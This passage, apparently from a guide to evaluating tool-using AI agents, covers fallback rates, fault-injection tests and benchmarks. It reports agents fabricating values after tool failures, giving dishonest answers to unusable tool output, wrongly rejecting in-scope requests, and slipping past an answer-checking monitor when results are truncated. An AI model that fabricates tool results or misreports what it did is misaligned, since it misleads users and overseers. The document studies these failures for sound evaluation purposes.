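The fallback adds 12 right answers but also 18 wrong ones, which a plain accuracy score would treat the same as 18 cases where the agent reported that it had failed. Searching the help pages gives about as many right answers with far fewer wrong ones. The difference of one right answer is too small to be meaningful, but the drop in wrong answers is worth testing on more questions.

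If the fallback only produces the final answer, the evaluator can save everything up to that point and rerun just the last step. This takes little compute and prevents random variation in the model's earlier outputs from affecting the comparison. If the fallback runs in the middle of a task, its result affects every later step, so the evaluator has to rerun the rest of the task and repeat each condition several times.

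Comparing results task by task is more informative than comparing two averages. If turning on the fallback changes 12 tasks from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation, even if the overall score rises by only a few points.

The evaluator should also check the log to confirm that each condition ran. Otherwise a broken condition can be mistaken for a finding of no effect, as happened in Zha and colleagues' first run.

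### How many traces to read

Some fallbacks leave no event in the log, so someone has to find them by reading traces. This usually yields a small sample, which provides little information about rare fallbacks.

Counting the answers that come from the fallback would matter for *ChartAgent* (Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues, 2025), which answers questions about charts using tools that measure things like the height of a bar. If the tools haven't given satisfactory results after 15 rounds, GPT-4o answers directly from the image. On the ChartX benchmark, ChartAgent scored 59.69 percent and GPT-4o alone scored 2.83 points less, so if the tools failed on every chart, the score would fall by only about 3 points.

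ChartAgent also sends charts with printed values to GPT-4o without trying the tools. Nothing has failed in these cases, so a reviewer has to count them separately from fallbacks, even though the same model produces the answer in both.

Suppose a reviewer reads 30 traces from such an agent and finds that two ended in the fallback. The observed rate r is 6.7 percent. The Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

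(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of traces, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. For two fallbacks in 30 traces, the interval runs from about 2 to 21 percent, so the agent might use its fallback as rarely as once in 50 tasks or as often as once in five.

Finding no fallbacks in a sample of traces doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n traces is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, so 30 traces without a fallback are still consistent with a rate of about 10 percent.

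| Traces read | Fallbacks found | 95% interval | Upper limit if none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 2% to 21% | 10% |
| 300 | 20 | 4% to 10% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 200 | 6% to 8% | 0.1% |

The same caution applies to some SEVerA figures. The GSM-Symbolic test set appears to have had 47 problems, so its fallback rate of 2.1 percent corresponds to a single case, with an interval of 0.4 to 11 percent. On Airline, the rate of 21.6 percent represents about eight conversations, with an interval of roughly 11 to 37 percent.

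These intervals assume that the reviewer picks traces at random and that fallbacks occur independently, but fallbacks often come in bursts. If the order database is down for an hour on Tuesday, 30 traces from that hour may all contain a fallback, and 30 from Wednesday may contain none. Sampling traces from many days helps. A program can count every fallback that the harness records, which removes the sampling error for those and lets the reviewer look for unrecorded ones, such as answers from memory after an empty search.

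## Testing whether the agent picks the default tool or fallback option correctly

In many agents, the model, not the harness, chooses the fallback. A router's options may include "other," a small model may be able to defer to a larger one, and an agent with a general search tool can use it for anything its other tools don't cover. Choosing one of these options doesn't raise an error, so an error log won't show whether the choice was right. An evaluator needs test cases where the right choice is known.

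### Two errors that ordinary accuracy hides

An agent can pick a regular option when none fits, or use the fallback when a regular option was right. Suppose a shop's support agent has `web_search` as its fallback. If a customer asks whether a postal strike is over and the agent searches the shop's help pages, it has missed the fallback. If it runs `web_search` to check on order 5512, it should have called `get_order` instead.

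Every request in an ordinary test set fits some regular option, so the fallback is never needed and a model that never picks it isn't penalized. Picking the fallback unnecessarily is usually marked wrong, but so is picking the wrong regular option, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate the two errors.

A test that always includes the right answer among the options can hide a very large error. In *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, Zhong, Li and Lai (2026) tested Jev, TypeSafe's typed decision model, which picks one option from a list and gives probabilities instead of writing text. They gave it 100 short arithmetic problems, each with three candidate answers and a "None" option. Jev picked the right answer 99 percent of the time when it was listed, but picked "None" only 7 percent of the time when all three candidates were wrong. For example, 674 + 27 − 60 is 641, but Jev chose 639 from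 the options 642, 639, 644 and "None".

Jev could identify these candidates as wrong. When Zhong and colleagues asked a separate true-or-false question about each one, Jev rejected all three in 99 percent of the problems. The failure also depends on the subject, since Jev rejected the wrong options in all 64 test cases about refund policy. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons in text before answering, made no errors on the arithmetic lists, whether or not they included the right answer.

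Other models make the opposite error and reject requests they should match to an intent. Lu and Wu (2026), in *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models*, gave several models a request and ten possible intents. Laya, another decision model, rejected 99.0 percent of the requests outside the system's scope, but also 48.8 percent of those whose correct intent was on the list.

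### The Paired Fallback Robustness Test

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Fallback*, designed a test that measures both errors on the same inputs. One of its datasets, TREC50, sorts questions into 50 categories by the kind of answer they ask for. "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?" belongs to the category "distance." The test turns this question into four requests:

1. The researchers draw fifteen other categories at random. Fourteen of them are regular options in every request.
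2. In the regular version, "distance" fills the fifteenth slot and is the right choice.
3. In the fallback version, the remaining category, here "mountain," takes that slot. "Distance" is now one of the categories that the fallback option, "Other," covers, so "Other" is the right choice.
4. The researchers write each version with two descriptions of "Other." One lists every category it covers, and the other defines it as any category that the remaining options don't represent.

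Every request has the same question, the same number of options and "Other" in the same position. A model called Intern chose "distance" in both regular requests. In the fallback version, it chose "Other" when the description listed the categories, but "mountain" when the description defined "Other" by exclusion.

| Measure | Share of inputs for which the model |
|---|---|
| Regular accuracy | picks the right regular option in the regular version |
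| False fallback rate | picks the fallback in the regular version |
| Fallback recall | picks the fallback in the fallback version |
| Joint correctness | gets both versions right under the same description |
| Pass rate | gets all four requests right |

A model can't get a high joint correctness score by always picking "Other" or by never picking it. Always picking it gives perfect fallback recall, and never picking it gives no false fallbacks, but joint correctness is zero in both cases.

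### Results for small decision models

Xie and colleagues ran the main test on four decision models with about 4 billion parameters each. The table gives their results on 450 requests from CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant. All columns except the last use the description that lists the categories.

| Model | Regular accuracy | False fallback rate | Fallback recall | Joint correctness | Pass rate |
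|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JevK5 | 93.8% | 1.6% | 57.3% | 55.8% | 40.9% |
| Intern | 91.1% | 6.9% | 68.7% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| Kev | 86.4% | 11.3% | 94.2% | 82.9% | 80.2% |
| SemIf | 78.2% | 15.8% | 78.7% | 62.4% | 58.2% |

Someone who chose a router by regular accuracy would pick JevK5, which has the lowest pass rate. Its false fallback rate is low because it rarely picks the fallback, even when it should. Across three datasets, pass rates ranged from 18.2 percent (Intern on TREC50) to 81.0 percent (Kev on a set of banking questions).

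Misunderstanding the question doesn't explain most of Intern's failures on TREC50. When asked to choose from all 50 categories, Intern classified 329 of the 500 questions correctly. On those 329, it was right 97.9 percent of the time in the regular version and 23.1 percent of the time in the fallback version, with "Other" defined by exclusion. Even when the request stated the correct category, JevK5's fallback recall was 71.1 percent with the list and 14.8 percent with the exclusion, though it got every regular version right.

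Listing the categories helped all four models on TREC50, but on CLINC150 SemIf's fallback recall was lower with the list (78.7 percent) than with the exclusion (93.3 percent). Which one did better could also depend on the fallback's position. For JevK5 on CLINC150, recall with the exclusion was 41.4 points lower than with the list when the fallback came first, and 35.2 points higher when it came eleventh. A result from a single prompt may therefore not hold after someone reorders the options.

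These rates come from small models that pick an option without writing out their reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B's perfect arithmetic results suggest that a model that reasons first may do much better. The rates are most relevant to builders who use a small model as a router to save time or money.

### Moving part of the choice into code

A builder can instead ask the model only for the category and have code look up whether that category has its own option. With this method, Intern's joint correctness on TREC50 was 65.8 percent. When Intern chose the option directly, it scored 21.0 percent with "Other" defined by exclusion and 51.8 percent with the better description.

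The lookup also raised the false fallback rate from 1.4 percent with the exclusion to 22.8 percent. "Other" covers 35 of the 50 categories, so when Intern outputs the wrong category, the code will usually send the question to "Other". That is acceptable if a person then receives the question and can redirect it, but less so if "Other" leads to a web search.

Another remedy is to pick the fallback whenever its probability exceeds a threshold, even if another option is more probable. A threshold chosen on separate problems raised Jev's rate of correct rejection in the arithmetic test from 7 to 79 percent, while its accuracy when the right answer was present fell only from 99 to 97 percent. But a threshold chosen for one task may not suit another. When Lu and Wu set one for Jev on encyclopedia entries and applied it to a test of emotions in text, Jev rejected 69.3 percent of the inputs whose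 right answer was on the list.

Decisions about when to defer to a larger model can involve arithmetic that code does better. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, the request gave the expected quality of a fast model and a slow one, the slow model's extra cost c, and a weight λ for that cost. The right choice was to defer if

quality of slow model − λc > quality of fast model

For a question about James Bond novels, the slow model's value was 0.95, the fast model's was 0.80, c was 0.20 and λ was 0.50. The left side is 0.95 − 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.85, which is more than 0.80, so Kev should have deferred to the slow model, but it chose the fast one. The researchers posed each question with two values of λ, one that favored each model. None of the four decision models got both versions of any question right. When the request included the results of the arithmetic, Kev and JevK5 got both versions of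 every question right.

### Skipped tools and unneeded calls

Agents may answer from memory when they need a tool, or call a tool when they could answer directly. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests for both errors with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that differs from what the model is likely to remember, such as an unexpected share price. If the answer contains the remembered value, the model didn't use the tool's result. The other 250 are control tasks, which offer the same tools but can be answered without them.

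| Failure | Kind of task | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-Skip | Needs a tool | Makes no valid tool call |
| Result-Ignore | Needs a tool | Calls the tool but doesn't use its result |
| Output-Fabrication | Needs a tool | Calls the tool but adds invented data |
| Unnecessary-Tool-Use | Control | Calls a tool anyway |

The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result correctly in 86.33 percent of the tasks that needed a tool. It skipped the tool in 11.80 percent, which accounts for most of its failures. Skipping was also the most common failure for every other model except Llama-3.1-8B. These figures depend on the grading, which combined fixed rules with two model judges. Grok-4.3 scored 80.67 percent under the rules alone.

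Only the control tasks, which needed no tools, could show how often Llama-3.1-70B calls tools unnecessarily. On the other 750 tasks, which did need tools, it used them correctly 62.58 percent of the time, close to the 65.28 percent of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. But it also called a tool in 77.73 percent of the control tasks, while Qwen2.5-7B never did. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on the controls was 8.91 percent, 89 points below that of Qwen2.5-72B, a model of nearly the same size. This measure counts every unneeded call as a failure, even if the final answer is right, so the gap mostly reflects unneeded calls.

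Always calling a tool was rare in this group. Apart from the two Llama models, none made an unneeded call in more than 1.61 percent of the controls. Soni attributes the habit to how the Llama models were trained. *HobbyLM* (2026) offers some support for this explanation, though from a model with only 500 million parameters. That model at first declined to call a tool in 15.3 percent of the cases where no tool was relevant, and adding longer conversations to its training data raised this to 90.7 percent.

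Evaluators need to score the answer to a control task as well as the tool call. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 simple questions, first with no tools and then with a related tool that couldn't help. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 percent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from 99.4 to 23.4 percent. That model called the tool in only 7.8 percent of cases, so an evaluator who counted only tool calls would have rated it highly. Without tools, it correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

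Paturi and colleagues found that adding a sentence to the system prompt explaining the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's share of correct answers to 64.4 percent. The sentence also made models use the tool somewhat less when they needed it, so a builder who adds one should retest the agent both on tasks that need the tool and on tasks that don't.

### When a search tool is the default

Whether a question needs a web search depends on what the model already knows, so a fixed label can be wrong for some models. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran each question without the tool, with a forced call, and with the model free to choose. If the forced call gives a better answer than no call, the model should have searched when it was free to choose.

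In a task that asked for descriptions of people, places and other entities, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it searched every time and 0.85 when it chose for itself. The results with and without search differed more on individual questions, and taking the better one for each question gives 0.94, with searches on 39 percent of questions. GPT-5.5 chose to search on 32 percent, often the wrong ones. Some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 is probably chance, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run and the 0.94 takes the better of two.

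A search can also make a good answer worse. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44 percent of the answers that were poor or mediocre without it and worsened 32 percent of those that were good.

A test should score unanswerable questions separately from answerable ones. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) paired questions such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state, with a version that names the country. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but the share of replies that correctly declined to answer the others fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, and the average for the other eight fell by only about 2.5 points.

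The same model can call tools too often on one task and too rarely on another. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), Qwen3-8B made unneeded tool calls in 38.2 percent of arithmetic cases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it skipped needed calls more often than it made unneeded ones. A test set that covers only one kind of request could lead a builder to correct the wrong error.

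### A wrong choice or a missing option

Agents with thousands of tools usually have a retriever, a search program that selects a shortlist for the model, and the model can't choose a tool that isn't on it. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately, using invented office tasks, catalogs of 32, 512 and 2,048 tools, and shortlists of 16. Of 4,536 runs, 1,113 (24.5 percent) ended before the model received anything because the shortlist lacked a required tool.

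With 2,048 tools, a retriever that compared words across the whole catalog found the required tools 19.4 percent of the time. A retriever that first picked a service, such as email or calendar, and then searched within it found them 77.8 percent of the time. Changing the model can't fix this, because the model doesn't do the retrieval. The 24.5 percent is an average over these catalogs and retrievers, so it doesn't predict the rate in any particular product.

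The benchmark stopped these runs, but a live agent would probably pass the incomplete shortlist to the model. The model should then choose a fallback, such as telling the user that no suitable tool is available. If it picked the nearest tool instead, both the retriever and the model would have made errors, and each would need its own fix.

A model may also reach its output limit before it chooses a tool. In the benchmark's other tests, the grader labeled 849 failures as tool-selection errors, but none of these runs contained a tool call, and in 838 of them the model had hit the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) per reply. Xu and colleagues raised the limit sixteenfold for the six setups it affected most. Showing these models 128 tools instead of 8 lowered their success rate by 43.7 points under the old limit and 2.7 points under the new one.

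Before recording a wrong choice, an evaluator should check that the model received the right option and finished its reply. A test set should include both requests whose right option has been removed and requests outside the system's scope, because an agent may reject them at different rates. With five possible intents on the list, Jev rejected 63.7 percent of requests whose right intent Lu and Wu had removed, and 77.0 percent of requests outside the system's scope.

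### A test set for the support agent

The shop needs a rule for which choice is right before it can score the agent's choices. Suppose the rule is that the agent should use `web_search` for public information that no other tool covers, and should tell the customer when it can't get private information or carry out a request.

| Customer's message | Tools offered | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Has the refund for order 5512 gone through? | All four | `get_order` |
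| The same message | All but `get_order` | Tell the customer it can't open the order |
| Can I return opened headphones? | All four | `search_help_pages` |
| The same message | All but `search_help_pages` | `web_search`, since the policy is also on the shop's public site |
| Is the postal strike over? | All four | `web_search` |
| Please change the address on order 5512. | All four | Tell the customer it can't do this, and offer a person |
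| What does "business day" mean? | All four | Answer without a tool |
| Where is my order? | All four | Ask for the order number |

The address request is a near miss because `get_order` fits its topic but can't do what the customer wants. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a model that, when no tool fit, called the one closest in topic and made up any missing arguments. Adding near misses to its training data raised its accuracy on such requests from 75.0 to 89.6 percent.

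Five messages of each kind make 40 requests, which one person can score by hand. For each trace, the scorer records whether the right tool was on the list, whether the model's reply was complete, which tool the model requested first (not which one ran), and whether the final answer was right. Rerunning the set with the `web_search` description reworded but its meaning unchanged shows how much the results depend on the wording.

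Suppose the agent chooses correctly on all 10 requests that need a regular tool, but on only 9 of the 20 that need a fallback. An ordinary test would have given it a perfect score. The 95 percent interval for its fallback recall runs from about 26 to 66 percent, which is too wide to compare two similar agents but narrow enough to show a serious problem. The scorer can read the 11 failures. If most of them are web searches for an order's status, the builder can add a line to the description of `web_search` saying that it can't access orders, and run the 40 requests again.

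## Making tools fail on purpose and grading the response

Evaluators break tools on purpose, a method called fault injection, because an ordinary test set runs with every tool working and can't show what an agent does when one breaks. Waiting for real outages is slow, and nobody may know the right answer afterward. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies fault injection to agents and traces its use in live services to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in the company's own systems to check that the systems could withstand them.

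A success rate isn't enough to grade such a test, because it counts honest failures and fabrications alike.

### Setting up a test

RetryRealistic, a test environment built by Kaynar and colleagues, is a good model for the procedure. It runs each task three times without a fault, then three times with each type of fault that applies to the task. The table shows how the shop could build such a test from the refund question. The test would use a copy of the order system, so that no real money moves, and a fifth tool, `list_payments`, which shows a customer's payments and refunds.

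| Part of the test | For the refund question |
|---|---|
| Clean baseline | The agent answers with every tool working |
| One fault at a known call | The first `get_order` call containing "5512" fails |
| Persistence rule | A timeout clears on half of all retries; a denied permission never clears |
| Alternative route | `list_payments` shows that no refund went out |
| Known right answer | The shop has not issued the refund |

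The clean baseline shows whether the agent can do the task. The persistence rule determines whether a retry can work. The alternative route keeps a correct answer possible; without it, the agent can at best report that it failed, so the test measures its honesty but not its ability to recover.

Injecting the fault at a fixed call gives every model the same problem at the same point. Random faults make comparison harder. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives each eligible tool step a chance λ of failing, so a task with k such steps has at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ. At λ = 0.1, this probability is 19 percent for a two-step task and 52 percent for a seven-step task. Long tasks then look fragile partly because they receive more faults.

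Each run gets one of three grades. It is correct if the agent says the shop hasn't issued the refund, fabricated if the agent says the money went out on Tuesday, and an honest failure if the agent says it couldn't open the order.

The reply about five to ten business days would also count as an honest failure because it states no result, even though it never mentions that the lookup failed. An evaluator who cares about this can grade replies that report the problem separately from replies that avoid the question.

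### Four agents and nine faults

RetryRealistic gives an agent eight tools that work on real files, small databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Its 30 tasks take two to seven tool calls each. Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents with nine types of fault in 2,100 faulted runs.

| Agent | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% |
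| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% |
| All four | 45.6% | 37.1% | 17.3% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4 had similar success rates, but about half of Haiku's failures were fabrications, compared with one in six of DeepSeek's.

The type of fault also made a large difference. The table shows six of the nine.

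| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% |

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, because it explains 6.1 percent of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8 percent. That conclusion depends heavily on one fault, partial results. Across the other eight faults, fabrication ranges only from 6 to 16 percent, a narrower spread than the one between models.

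Some of these fabrications may be ordinary mistakes, because the grade covers any wrong answer stated as fact. The published outcomes cover only the runs with deliberate tool failures, so a reader can't subtract the errors the same agents make when every tool works.

### Why a truncated result passes unnoticed

Different faults affected different tools and tasks, so the table can't show that partial data itself causes fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues tested this directly by changing only what the tool returned and keeping the task, the failing call and the persistence rule the same. Each version had 324 runs.

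| What the tool returned | Correct | Honest failure | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0% | 22.8% | 35.2% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 24.7% | 19.8% |
| A message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 23.5% | 16.0% |

The share of honest failures barely changes. Nearly all of the difference is between correct and fabricated answers, so the message seems mainly to have prompted agents to look for the data elsewhere. In the main test, agents rarely found a way around a denied permission, and most reported the failure. When Kaynar and colleagues let the agents repair file permissions, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers on that fault rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0 to 4.2 percent.

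The agent accepts faulty data on first contact and builds its answer on it, a mechanism Kaynar and colleagues call silent ingestion. In the revenue example, the agent added up genuine rows, and nothing indicated that half of the data was missing.

The retry counts fit this account. In 91 percent of runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulted call at most once. After persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0 percent of runs, compared with 20.7 percent for those that retried at most once. We would expect the opposite pattern if agents invented answers because many attempts had failed.

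Without written reasoning, the agents got just as many answers right, but their fabrication rate rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent overall and from 38 to 52 percent on partial results.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, got what looks like the opposite result for truncated data. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for single values, such as an account balance, and made every tool call return something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value without warning or gave a false reason for withholding one. With a typical operator's prompt, the rates were:

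| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error or a timeout | error | 0.0% |

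In this test, the truncated response broke off before the balance, so there was clearly no number to report. In RetryRealistic, the remaining rows were enough to compute a plausible total. Both results make sense if the danger comes from a faulty response that still seems to provide an answer. An evaluator testing for this should cut a list in half rather than cut off a single value.

The studies' results also differ for visible errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash was never dishonest after a visible error, but the agents in RetryRealistic fabricated in 6 to 15 percent of runs with faults such as timeouts, locked databases and denied permissions. The RetryRealistic tasks had several steps and more than one source of data, so the agents had more chances to go wrong after the error.

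### Grading against a known answer

Kaynar and colleagues first asked language models to sort runs into behavioral categories such as retry loop, goal drift and fabrication. Two judge models chose the same category for 67 percent of 216 runs. When the same judges compared each final answer with the correct one and chose among the three outcomes, they agreed on 94 percent.

Cohen's κ adjusts such figures for the agreement that would occur by chance:

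κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With three outcomes, chance agreement was about one third, so κ was about (0.94 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.91. For the behavioral categories, κ was 0.58.

A judge that knows the revenue was 48,750 can easily see that 32,000 is wrong. It is harder to decide whether the agent drifted from its goal or fabricated an answer, because the judge has to interpret a long trace and both descriptions may fit. High agreement doesn't prove the grades are right, because the two judges and the model that assigned the published grades all belong to the Claude family and could share a bias. An evaluator should still check a sample by hand.

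### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to reduce fabrication. Once an error appears in the trace, a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and may send the agent advice. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor makes these checks:

1. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
2. If the answer is a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved.
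3. For other values, code searches the tool outputs and objects if none of the answer's main values appears there.
4. A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection. An earlier version relied only on a model's judgment of whether the answer was fabricated, and rejected 39 right answers along with 46 wrong ones.

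The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 percent and raised correct answers from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. It added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, and the agent itself averaged 11 steps. Sonnet 4.6 is stronger than any of the four agents, so part of the gain may come from its advice rather than from the checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained less than the others because its correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points, although its fabrications also fell by 6.9 points.

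On partial results, the monitor cut fabrication only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. It activates after an error, and a truncated result doesn't produce one, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. Even if it had, the checks on the final answer would often have passed. If the agent reports a total of 32,000, the code adds up the same truncated rows and also gets 32,000. Catching this mistake requires information from outside the result, such as the number of rows in the full table.

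### Noticing a fault and acting on it

RetryRealistic's grades describe how a run ended. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, also recorded whether the agent treated the faulty result as a problem and whether it changed its next action. Six models ran 1,920 trials on 24 tasks in areas such as travel booking and share trading. Each fault occurred only once. In some trials, a tool call returned an error because of a timeout, a missing tool or a renamed parameter. In others, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 percent.

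The agents reported a problem in 91.3 percent of trials where the tool returned an explicit error, 58.8 percent where it returned a wrong value, and 26.8 percent where the call had worked. If false alarms are as likely when the value is wrong as when the call works, the wrong value itself prompted a report in only about (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 44 percent of trials.

Kraishan paired three reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. The difference in noticing faults was clearest for the Qwen pair, and three pairs are too few to support a general rule.

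This seems to conflict with RetryRealistic, where removing written reasoning made fabrication more common, but the two studies used different methods. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning and graded their answers. Kraishan compared separate versions and graded what they wrote after the fault, so a reasoning model that noticed the problem but didn't mention it would count as not noticing.

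Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it left the environment in the same state as a clean run by the same model. The study's comparison of clean runs with each other is worth copying, because two clean runs matched only 63.3 percent of the time. Trials with timeouts matched a clean run 59.6 percent of the time, which is close to that baseline. Only the missing tool, at 39.9 percent, clearly reduced recovery. The measure doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so an agent that reports a wrong balance but changes nothing in the environment can still count as recovered.

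*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in larger models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and tests visible errors and wrong values, each as both a temporary and a permanent fault. The table shows the average share of faults that nine models recovered from when the prompt warned them that tools might fail. The bottom row is derived from the published gaps.

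| | Fault clears on a retry | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong value in a valid format | about 28% | about 18% |

When a tool fails permanently in ToolMaze, the agent must switch to another tool or, if none exists, stop. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on tasks without faults but only 4.9 points in recovery.

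### Permanent faults and answers from memory

Most of these studies chose their faults by hand. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based theirs on bug reports. They had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol, then matched their mix of faults to the results. About 91 percent of the faults in the mix are permanent, and 71 percent are explicit errors. They ran 25 tasks with two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks. The faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model was not detectably better at resisting them.

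In the traces that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the models never identified a fault as permanent. They usually attributed the failure to a wrong parameter, then repeated the call with a small change or tried a related tool. Overall, agents called the same tool again after 21 percent of failed calls, switched to another after 57 percent, and stopped using tools after 22 percent. The longest loop had 12 retries in a row.

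Switching tools couldn't help much here because once the software drew a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call, whichever tool the agent used. The test therefore resembles a failure of the whole server, and in many runs the best available response was to report it. The scoring doesn't reward such reports, and an agent that said it couldn't search Google Maps and offered to try another approach scored zero on every measure. The 60 percent fall in the average score includes both runs where the agent reported the failure and runs where it invented an answer.

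Some agents answered from memory. In one run, gpt-oss-120B did unit conversions without calling the conversion tool. The judge gave the answer 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for tool use. Iannillo and colleagues found good answers with almost no tool evidence in 27 of 450 runs with faults, but also in 21 of 450 without them. In 17 of the 27, the agent never called a tool, so no fault could have caused the behavior.

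The count misses some cases where the agent answered from memory. In another run, the tool for finding academic conferences denied access, and the agent relied on its own knowledge instead. The run scored 9.4 for task completion and 9.8 for tool use, so Iannillo and colleagues classed it as unaffected by the fault.

When a tool fails, an answer from memory can be acceptable for a unit conversion, because conversion factors don't change. But a remembered conference date may be out of date, and the model has no record of whether a shop has refunded order 5512. To catch answers from memory, an evaluator can use values that the model has never seen, or ones that conflict with its memory, as in ToolFailBench.

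### False values in later calls

A wrong value can do more damage when other steps depend on it. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 327 retail tasks that each need at least five different tool calls. The agent has to search for its tools in a catalog of 1,665. In the harder settings, the benchmark replaces some of the needed tools with broken or unsuitable ones but always leaves at least one route to the answer. For example, a replacement for `get_refund_status` might return an error or report the refund status as "tuna."

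Agents used the false value as an argument in a later tool call after 42.2 percent of silent failures. The rate was 55.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 75.5 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Agents never did this with an explicit error message, but some still searched for tools that would use the missing output, as if the call had worked.

GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 percent of the tasks with no replacements, about 30 percent when one randomly chosen route remained, and 11.4 percent when only the longest route remained. The last figure reflects both the faults and the difficulty of a longer route. When Liu and colleagues told agents that had stopped with a wrong answer to keep exploring, most models improved by less than 5 points.

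The models also failed in different ways. When no tools were replaced, GPT-5.4 ended 77.3 percent of its planning failures by saying it couldn't determine the answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without reaching an answer in 90.8 percent of its failures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 63.1 percent of tasks, more than GPT-5.4, but gave a wrong value in 58.8 percent of its failures, or roughly one in five of all its tasks. An accuracy ranking would place DeepSeek-V4-Flash above GPT-5.4 without showing how often it gives wrong values.

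### What an added instruction can change

Four of the studies tested whether a change to the prompt would help, and their results differ widely.

| Study | Instruction | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Check whether each result is what you expected | Noticed 60.6% of wrong values | 59.6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report unavailable data and never invent a value | Fabricated in 17.3% of runs | 13.7% |
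| Zhu and colleagues | Tools may fail, and these are ways to recover | Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 26.4% of faulted tasks | 46.3% |
| Sethi and colleagues | Write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering | Dishonest in 14.1% of answers | 0.9% |

Sethi and colleagues argue that their line works because it gives the model an alternative to answering. When the model was instructed to verify the result but given no such alternative, 6.5 percent of answers were still dishonest. They also examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none includes instructions for handling a tool failure.

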